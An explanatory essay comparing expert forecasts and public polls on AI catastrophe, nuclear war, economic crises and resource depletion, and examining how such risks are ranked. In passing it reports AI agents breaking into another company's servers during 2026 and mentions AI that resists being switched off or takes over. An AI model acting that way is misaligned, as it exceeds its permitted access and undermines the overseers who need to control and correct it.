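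Ord discusses running out of fossil fuels, water and metals under environmental damage, so by his estimates AI is about a hundred times as likely as depletion to ruin humanity's future. He does not list economic collapse. His ratio of AI risk to nuclear war risk is also about a hundred, compared with about five in the tournament, partly because he counts permanent loss of control as well as extinction. That raises the figure for AI much more than the figure for nuclear war. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

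Other well-known estimates cover almost the whole range from zero to one. They come from Axios, Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), and *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", with no agreed meaning |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
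| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans dead within a decade |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Far below the chance of nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |

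Averaging the second column would be misleading because the definitions in the third column differ. Definitions also get lost when people repeat the estimates. Axios describes Amodei's estimate as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the top of his range as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

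Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He later told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, perhaps within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. These statements are consistent, because people who must decide whether to act need some number, even a bad one, and in practice they tend to treat "I don't know" as zero.

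The results of small polls depend mostly on who was asked. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts in the Nordic countries about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and others refused to guess. Among 59 people at a February 2026 meeting of leaders in the field of existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but people who had concluded that the risk was tiny would be unlikely to have chosen that career.

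Polling language models doesn't yet help estimate the risk. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, and their typical answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' latest median. He warns that the models probably repeat published polls and reflect choices their developers made in training. The models' agreement with the researchers is therefore no evidence that either estimate is right.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

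All of these surveys leave out the economy, resources or both, but the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers every danger compared here. The Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations to score the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten, then ranked the risks by average score.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
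|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |
| Shortages of natural resources | Below 10th | 6th |
| Economic downturn | 11th | 24th |
| Bursting of an asset bubble | 18th | 27th |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 22nd | 23rd |

In this ranking, the economy is a more serious danger than AI or resource shortages up to 2028, but a less serious one up to 2036. The ranking is the closest thing to a direct expert answer on which danger is nearer, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

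An expert who thinks a risk would be terrible but very unlikely can't record those two judgments separately in a single severity score, and respondents seem to have mixed them. A disaster caused by AI would presumably be about as bad in 2028 as in 2036, so the jump from 30th to 5th makes sense mainly if respondents thought a disaster was unlikely so soon. The Forum suggests this too, and adds that some may have counted AI's harms under other headings, such as disinformation, which ranks second over two years.

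Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose three risks score 5.0, 4.9 and 3.0 out of 7. They rank first, second and third, although the first two are practically tied and the third is far behind. If many of the 33 average scores are close together, a small change in opinion could move a risk up or down ten places.

The Forum also asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of respondents, just behind economic downturn with 5%. With about 1,300 respondents, that gap is around 13 people. AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten in lists based on the average of everyone's scores. A small minority who fear AI above everything can push it up a list when each person picks one risk, but they make little difference to an average.

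The categories also differ in severity. "Economic downturn" includes an ordinary recession. "Harmful outcomes of AI" can mean anything from lost jobs to a takeover, so nobody can say how many respondents who scored AI highly had a takeover in mind.

The Forum published its report on 14 January 2026, about six weeks before the Iran war began, so respondents answered before the oil shock and the summer's AI break-ins. They ranked armed conflict between states second among the risks for 2026, but moved resource shortages down two places on the ten-year list from the year before. Both energy and AI might well rank higher on the two-year list if the Forum repeated the survey now.

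### How far records and opinions can be compared

Some researchers think that probability estimates of AI risk shouldn't guide policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author argue that these estimates don't come from any validated method, unlike almost every other forecast that a policymaker sees. They argue that putting a number on a hunch makes it look like a measurement, and that governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, which a forecaster's gut feeling doesn't provide. Narayanan objects to forecasts of AI extinction in particular, not to forecasting in general, and he advises the Institute's own expert panel.

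The objection is right that the estimates are too imprecise to base a budget on the difference between 2.4% and 5%. It is less persuasive as a reason to set the danger aside. A nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, like an AI takeover, has never happened, yet governments have prepared for one since the 1950s without a validated probability.

Opinions are most useful when the same people judge different dangers at the same level of severity. If superforecasters are generally too reluctant to give high probabilities, their figures for AI and nuclear war will both be too low, but the order may still be right. Comparing an opinion about one danger with the recorded frequency of another is much more likely to mislead, because such a bias affects only the opinion. The panel's question about AI events that kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage could eventually help, because events of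 that size may become common enough to count. Until then, the evidence for each danger is as follows.

| Danger | Record of past events | Expert opinion | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disaster in one country | 152 falls in output since 1870, about 3.5% a year | Severity ranks for milder downturns | How often it happens, with wars included |
| Interruption of energy supply | Five serious cases in 52 years, about 10% a year | No probability for a global catastrophe | How often it happens, from very few cases |
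| Depletion of oil, water or metals | Measured trends in prices, output and water levels, but no count of collapses | 6th in severity over ten years; Ord's 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage | Whether it is getting worse, not when it becomes a disaster |
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | None | 4% to 8% by 2100 | Its order relative to AI, where the same people judged both |
| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | None | 2.4% to 5% by 2100 in the 2026 panel | Its order relative to nuclear war, but not to recessions |
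| AI takeover that leaves people alive | None | Only as part of wider questions, with a median of 10% and no deadline | Almost nothing about timing |

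## What the public fears, and why its order differs from the experts'

Polls put the share of people who worry about AI at between 4% and 73%. Opinion has changed over the years, but much of that range comes from differences in what the polls ask. Someone can fear an event, think it unlikely, and still care more about many other things.

### How afraid people are

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans' fears since 2014. People rate their fear of each event on a long list rather than choosing between events. In April 2026 the university questioned 1,221 adults. According to KPQ's *America's Top Fears Just Changed* (2026), 61.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials, the most common fear, and 58% feared another world war. AI harming the political process came third with 51.9%, economic or financial collapse sixth with 50.6%, and AI hurting the economy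 seventh with 49.7%.

The economic fear and the two AI fears are practically tied. The survey has a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points, so Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) calls the order from third to tenth place a toss-up. Neither AI fear is about a takeover. One is that AI will harm politics, for example through fake videos that swing an election. The other is that AI will hurt the economy, which is as much an economic fear as a fear of machines.

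Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) covers resources better. It reports that 54.5% feared pollution of drinking water, 47.1% a collapse of the electrical grid, and 39.0% a devastating drought, compared with 58.2% for economic collapse and 49.2% for AI replacing people at work. The list has no entry for running out of oil or water. Pollution can make plentiful water undrinkable, and a storm or a cyberattack can bring down a grid whose power stations have enough fuel, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people fear depletion.

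Chapman changed its polling firm after the 2025 survey, for which SSRS questioned 1,015 adults (Chapman University, 2025), so comparing the 2025 and 2026 results is risky. Eight of the top ten fears in 2026 were also on the 2025 list, and seven of them had become less common, by 2.6 to 8 points. Fear of economic collapse fell by 7.6 points even though the price of oil hit a record in the month of the 2026 survey. It seems more likely that the new firm's methods lowered most of the figures than that Americans had calmed down. The exception was fear of a world war, which rose by 2.7 points, and the war with Iran is an obvious reason.

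The lower figures also helped AI reach the top ten. A share of 49.7% was enough for seventh place in 2026 but would have ranked 17th in 2025. Fear of AI replacing workers, which Chapman asked about in both years, ranked one place above climate change in 2025 and just below it in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. So the survey is weak evidence of a sudden rise in fear of AI.

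### Concern about human survival

In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked directly about AI ending humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the highest figure, with 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). In April 2023 the polling company YouGov had found 46% at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Some of the increase is probably real, but Quinnipiac's wording is also milder. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly say they are concerned about something AI "could potentially" do.

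Far fewer people think extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran in mid-September, after the summer's break-ins and several warnings from AI researchers. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction.

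None of these questions seems to have had a deadline, and a deadline can change the answers considerably. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but 22% thought so for fifty years.

Even among the risks of AI, people worry more about other harms than about a takeover. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs being lost, and 54% of inequality growing. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a September survey.

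In the October poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. This answer is closer to a takeover than it might seem, because it resembles the gradual loss of influence that some researchers fear. But the resemblance is imperfect, since many people were probably thinking of students who can't write an essay without a chatbot rather than of governments that no longer need voters.

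### Why belief in extinction rarely makes AI a priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. While 27% called extinction from AI likely, 25% did so without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else, a difference that may be due entirely to rounding.

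Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger seems theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use. Jain expects opinion to change quickly after a crisis, as it did when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

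Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe three psychological barriers that fit this explanation. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in AI policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. But Rethink Priorities had found something similar in 2023. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it much more, while a belief in extinction made less difference. In daily life, 72% of respondents worried about AI only a little or not at all.

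A feeling of helplessness may also matter. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, a truck driver from Minnesota brings up the film *The Terminator*, but his main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He says of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". It makes sense for someone in his position to worry about the mortgage instead.

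Many of the 27%, though, may have meant only that the idea doesn't sound absurd, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as settled beliefs. Answering a pollster has no consequences, and people who really expected extinction soon would probably vote differently from everyone else.

### What happens when people have to choose

AI ranks far lower when people must choose a single threat. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8% and AI only 4%, behind even an asteroid impact. Yet 22% of respondents had said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so a change in opinion can't explain the difference.

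Suppose everyone in a country gives nuclear war a 6% chance of ending humanity and AI a 5% chance. If a pollster asked them for the most likely cause, nobody would choose AI, although they all consider it nearly as dangerous as nuclear war. The World Economic Forum has the same problem when it asks experts to choose the most likely crisis of the year from 33 risks.

Letting people rate each danger separately avoids this problem, but their answers can then contradict each other. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of extinction. AI ranked fifth, with 46% concerned about it, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought humanity was likely to end within the next thousand years from any cause. These answers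 are inconsistent unless many people were thinking of a nuclear war more than a thousand years away, because nuclear weapons can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined.

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story feels more probable than a general one because it is easier to picture, although every added detail makes it less probable. People polled only about AI will therefore tend to rate extinction as more likely than they would if they considered the future as a whole.

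The order also depends on whether people are asked about likelihood or concern. An act of God ranked third for likelihood in YouGov's list, at 62%, but only 42% were concerned about one. Presumably some believers expect God to end the world and aren't worried by the prospect.

### Answers from outside the United States

Britons seldom name AI as a likely cause of human extinction unless someone suggests it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. They weighted the answers to match the population and estimated that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI. In 2023 YouGov instead gave Britons a list and let them pick up to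 three causes. In that poll 17% chose AI, almost twice the share Elsey and Moss estimated, while only 38% chose climate change.

People seem to have picked about two causes from YouGov's list but wrote down three when they had to think of their own. Most causes should therefore have been chosen less often from the list, but AI was chosen more often. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI but find it plausible once they see it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. A similar exercise by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, found that 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI unprompted, so Britain isn't unusual.

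Climate change also ranks ahead of AI outside the rich countries. In August 2024 pollsters questioned 10,659 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States for The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. According to The Elders' *Existential threats*, 76% saw climate change as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 60% for AI. Asked about specific harms from AI, 81% worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% about cyberattacks.

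The Munich Security Index also covers economic crises. It gives equal weight to five judgments about each risk, including how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how well prepared the country is. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports that people in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, are most concerned about cyberattacks, economic or financial crises, and disinformation. Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy* reports that people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa put climate change first, and that autonomous robots and AI have climbed twelve places in five years. Because the index combines severity with urgency, a moderately bad crisis expected next year can rank above a much worse one expected in 2050.

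The different types of question give these results for AI.

| Type of question | Poll | What people had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Fear | KPQ on Chapman's survey, US, April 2026 | They are afraid of AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |
| Size of risk | The Pulse of NH, US, October 2026 | There is a high risk of extinction | 33% |
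| Likelihood | The Argument, US, June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Own words | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9% |
| Priority | The Argument, US, June 2026 | AI is one of their two top issues | 6% |
| Forced choice | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

AI ranks lower among the public's fears the more a question forces people to choose between threats. The last result is more than three years old, and AI would probably rank higher in a forced choice now.

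### Why the public and the experts differ

The public thinks extinction from AI is more likely than forecasters do, but ranks it lower relative to nuclear war. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier American survey in which the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. That is five times as high as the median among the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament and about forty times as high as the superforecasters'. But both of those groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to wipe out humanity, while the public puts nuclear war far ahead. The public's high estimates and its low ranking of AI therefore need separate explanations.

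#### Vivid and recent events

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. A few years later, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to compare causes of death. About 80% thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Newspapers report tornadoes but hardly ever report a death from asthma, and the respondents thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

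This probably helps keep AI below nuclear war. Most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and remember a pandemic, whereas an AI takeover has happened only in films. In Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025), Christopher Bader, the sociologist who leads the university's survey, says that rare events can feel like daily threats if the media show them vividly and often. Fear of crime has kept rising in the survey while crime has fallen, and fears of economic collapse rise and fall with the tone of public debate more than with economic data.

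Americans' general opinion of AI hardly changed over the summer of 2026, though fear should have risen sharply if availability mattered most. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Yet 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, only three points more than in August. Quinnipiac got much the same result in September as in March when it asked whether AI does more harm than good in daily life. The news may still have changed what people think about extinction in particular.

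Reacting to news can be reasonable. When AI agents break into another company's servers, people have good reason to raise their estimate of what such agents might do next. People are biased when they ignore dangers that don't make news, such as an aquifer that drops by a metre a year.

#### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's later work explains why some dangers frighten people more than their death toll would suggest. In a study from the late 1970s, he, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors put it 20th. The professionals' rankings largely followed annual deaths. The other groups could also estimate deaths fairly well, but they based their rankings on other things.

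In 1987, Slovic grouped the qualities that shape how people see risks into two factors. "Dread" is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. "Unknown risk" is high when a danger is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

An AI takeover would score high on both factors. That could help explain why a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from something that has never happened. It could also help explain why about eight in ten, according to the Los Angeles Times, think it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Nuclear war inspires at least as much dread, so AI doesn't rank above it. Recessions are frequent and familiar, so the theory predicts that people will fear them less than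 their frequency would justify. But an economic collapse that wipes out a family's savings also inspires dread, and half of Americans fear one.

Evidence conflicts on whether people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. If that were the main reason, those who use AI most should fear it least. Chapman found this in 2026, according to Marketplace. YouGov found the opposite in 2023, when 63% of regular users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age could explain part of YouGov's result, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those over 65, and young people probably used AI more. The early users of 2023 may also have been unusually interested in AI and its dangers.

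The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has criticised Slovic's approach because its two factors predict a group's average ratings well but explain much less of why one person is more afraid than another. For example, they are better at explaining why people fear nuclear power more than swimming than at explaining why some people fear AI more than others do.

#### Very small probabilities

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million, so their estimates depend on the scale a researcher offers. In the American survey where the median estimate for extinction from AI was about 15%, the most common answer was about 1%. Some people may have used 1% to mean "hardly any chance".

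When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, their median answer was about 5%. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and their odds before answering, and its median was about 1 in 15 million. A gap that large suggests that most people had no fixed estimate in mind. The examples may have pulled people's answers too far down, so the lower median isn't necessarily more accurate.

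People also react too little to differences between small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated this in 1992 from people's choices between gambles. They described the weight w that a person gives to a probability p as

w = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses they put γ at 0.69. A 1% chance of a loss then counts as if it were about 4%, and a 10% chance as if it were about 17%, so a loss that is ten times as likely gets only about four times the weight. Gambles for money differ from catastrophes, but if the pattern carries over, the public would probably treat a remote AI takeover and a fairly common economic disaster as closer in probability than they are.

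#### Who counts as an expert

Part of the gap comes from who becomes an expert, because people who find the idea of an AI catastrophe silly seldom make a career of studying it. Studying the evidence could also make people more worried. Comparing specialists with the public can't separate these two effects.

The insurer AXA is a useful comparison because it asks experts and the public about the same risks. Its experts come from the company and its professional networks, according to Insurance News' *Global heating tops fears amid 'deepening polycrisis'*, so they work in insurance rather than AI safety. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the experts ranked AI and big data as the top risk for the first time, while the public moved AI from seventh place to second, behind climate change. This one-place difference suggests that much of the gap in other surveys comes from whom the organisers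 invite and what they ask. AXA's category also includes privacy and biased decisions, so a high rank doesn't mean that insurers expect a takeover.

Members of the public also differ in temperament. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, which found that about a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. These people rated global risks, including climate change, pandemics and AI, as more severe than others did, and feared them more. Their answers will raise the figure for AI in any poll, but also the figures for other risks. In YouGov's poll, one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including an alien invasion.

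### Where the public sides with some experts against others

The public ranks nuclear war above AI as a threat. The superforecasters of 2022 thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the specialists put AI first. The public's agreement with the superforecasters is partly accidental, because most polls of the public ask about extinction, which the superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause.

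The public and AI researchers agree that AI's more ordinary harms deserve more concern than extinction. Far more researchers were seriously concerned about AI spreading falsehoods than about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and the public worries more about hacking and lost jobs than about extinction. Toby Ord and others who study existential risk would object that frequency is the wrong measure, since people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. More knowledge of AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters most.

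AXA's insurers and the World Economic Forum's respondents disagree about AI, and the public agrees with the insurers. Over two years, the Forum's respondents put AI near the bottom of their list and an economic downturn far above it, which is closer to the view of people in the G7. There is less evidence on resources. Atlas Magazine (2025) gives the experts' top ten from AXA's previous survey, in which AI came fourth, natural resources and biodiversity sixth, the economy seventh, energy eighth and financial stability ninth. The experts answered before the oil shock of 2026, and energy might well have ranked higher a year later.

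### Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from real problems. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, and so did the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in *Scientific American*. The claim can mean that individuals stop caring about other harms, or that governments, funders and the media do.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and so attracts hype and investment, which draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The claim about causes is the weakest part, because ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply and could also have caused the fear of extinction. Hype also doesn't have to reduce attention to present harms, because journalists who write more about AI may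 write more about its faults.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants were divided into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capabilities. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.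 In the third, they gave all three ratings.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms after reading about extinction. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

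One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the result just missed the usual threshold. When the third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 people, the change was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests this experiment rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so if headlines about extinction distract individuals from AI's present harms, the effect is small.

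These experiments are weaker evidence about worries outside AI, such as the economy or energy. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important people thought other social problems were, but the article reports no result for this. The ratings are also limited because a participant can give every danger nine out of ten, so one concern can rise without another falling. Finally, reading five headlines once differs from hearing about rogue AI every day for months.

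Polls give some indirect evidence on whether fear of AI crowds out other fears. Fear of economic collapse fell in Chapman's survey in the same year that two AI fears entered the top ten, but the switch to a new polling firm explains this better than crowding out does, because people rated each fear separately and most other fears fell by similar amounts. The Argument's poll made voters choose between issues, and 6% named AI. If every voter named two issues, AI took only 3% of the choices, so it could have displaced little else. The Los Angeles Times reports that about as many Americans want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control.

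The findings on individuals may not apply to institutions, because parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against simple distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Testing that would require records of what committees debated and which projects lost their grants, which a survey of the public can't provide.

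## How the dangers have been ranked, and which criteria decide the order

Most people who rank these dangers compare only two of them, or give a score without reasons. Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist who blogged about oil and the economy, compared four and explained each step in *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010), an essay on the website Resilience. He ranked machine intelligence as the gravest threat to humanity, followed by climate change, peak oil and the financial crisis, and he thought the graver threats would do their main damage later.

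### Staniford's tests

Staniford ranked peak oil above the financial crisis because people can renegotiate debts but not a physical shortage of oil. Societies had also survived many defaults, but nobody had lived through a world oil peak, and transport would have to change within a few decades.

He ranked climate change above peak oil because an oil shortage raises petrol prices, which immediately makes drivers think about smaller cars. Rich societies waste so much fuel that he thought they could cope by becoming a few per cent more efficient each year, with commuters switching to scooters if necessary. He saw more danger in countries fighting over the remaining oil or turning too much food into fuel. Climate change doesn't raise petrol prices in the same way, and by the time the damage convinces everyone, much more is already on the way, because oceans warm slowly and power stations last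 for decades.

Staniford ranked machine intelligence first because innovation causes that problem. Climate change, by contrast, calls for innovation, which industrial societies are good at.

The danger Staniford saw in machines was mass job loss, not a takeover. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected that by the mid-2030s the computers built each year would process more information than all of humanity. Staniford accepted that computers would keep getting faster, but thought human-like reasoning needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. From working in technology start-ups, he knew that companies buy products such as automated phone systems because they then need fewer staff, whether or not callers are better off. He therefore expected machines as capable as people to end up with all the jobs. Well before that, a growing number of people would find that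 the economy had no use for them. This is closer to gradual disempowerment than to software that resists being switched off, so the essay doesn't support ranking a sudden AI takeover first.

The order depends on using a different test at each step. Mass unemployment belongs near the bottom by the test that put debt there, because it is not a physical limit. The machines would produce plenty, and a parliament could tax their owners and share out the money. Unemployment also gives immediate warning, since people notice when their wages stop. Staniford doubted that welfare would solve the problem, because people need to feel useful. He may be right, but that is a political and psychological problem, and he ranked such problems below physical ones when he compared debt with oil.

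The price test is more useful because it explains why overpumped groundwater can be harder to deal with than scarce oil. Farmers who pay nothing for the water have little reason to stop pumping it.

Staniford also never estimated how likely any of the four dangers was. He ranked them by date and gravity alone, so a very unlikely catastrophe could rank above a less serious event that was almost certain. When a reader asked why the graver danger always came later, he admitted that he had forced the timing of the last two a little to keep the pattern neat.

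### How his order has held up

The financial crisis passed, as he expected. Greece's private creditors took heavy losses in 2012, but Greece kept the euro and civilisation continued.

He was also right to doubt that oil output had peaked in 2008. He thought it "pretty much inconceivable" that the peak would come later than about 2030. That date may still prove correct, but probably because people want less oil, not because of the physical limit he had in mind. He had feared that a shortage would lead to war, but in 2026 the reverse happened. Consumers and governments reacted to the high prices within months, as he had predicted.

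Innovation has helped with climate change, as the cost of solar electricity has fallen by about 90% since 2010. But the world still emits more carbon dioxide than it did then, which fits his point that fuel prices don't reflect the damage.

Staniford's evidence on jobs was weaker. He extended a graph of the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who had a job, but he did so in early 2010, just after a deep recession. The share was then about 81%, down from around 95% in the early 1950s. A straight line through those two points falls by a quarter of a percentage point a year and reaches 77% in 2026, but the share had recovered to about 86% by 2019. It is fairer to compare years when the economy was strong. The share was about 89% in 1999, between 87% and 88% in 2007, and 86% in 2019, so the decline is real but slow. Even the straight line would still be near 59% in 2100. The graph also left out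 women, whose employment rate in the same age group reached a record of about 75% in 2024.

AI has probably reversed the order in which his last two dangers would arrive. He expected the worst climate damage in the second half of the century and a "singularity" later still, whereas most current forecasts of very capable AI fall between 2028 and 2050. Researchers did make a breakthrough that nobody could have dated in 2010, by training programs on huge amounts of text rather than by copying the brain as Kurzweil had expected. But AI could arrive earlier without being the graver danger.

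### Writers who put oil first

The Polish science journalist Andrzej Pieńkowski thought oil was the resource most likely to run short first (*When It Rains, It Pours*, 2011). He compares civilisation to an old block of flats where a faulty hairdryer causes a power surge, which breaks a neighbour's washing machine, and the leaking water knocks out the whole building's electricity. An oil shortage would start a similar chain by raising fuel prices several times over within a few years, which would make food more expensive and cause unrest. Meanwhile, melting glaciers would leave some rivers dry for part of the year, and a single pest could destroy a crop that farmers everywhere had planted.

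He thought the shortage would come as a surprise because a few large producers were hiding the truth. OPEC had not responded to high prices by pumping more, and he took this as a sign that its fields were nearly empty. But prices collapsed in 2014, partly because OPEC refused to cut its output. If its fields had been nearly empty, it would not have needed to consider a cut. He also thought electric cars were too expensive to help.

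Pieńkowski's domino argument, that one crisis sets off the next, deserves more attention because it doesn't depend on geology. A war can start the chain just as well as a depleted oil field can. The 2026 oil shock hurt poor importers badly, but oil stocks, alternative routes and lower demand helped to keep the world economy growing. One crisis is therefore less likely to set off the next than Pieńkowski thought, at least while there are stocks to draw on.

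Other writers still rank energy shortage first. *The great energy descent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that plenty of oil will remain in the ground but expects it to become less affordable every year. It concludes that world output, which depends on energy, is likely to go through a long decline. Our Finite World's *Too many promises; too few future physical goods* (2025) rejects Staniford's distinction between promises and physical things. It argues that a debt is a claim on future goods, and making those goods takes energy, so an energy shortage could lead to defaults. The connection is real, but defaults are poor evidence of a shortage. Argentina defaulted in 2001, when oil cost about $25 a barrel.

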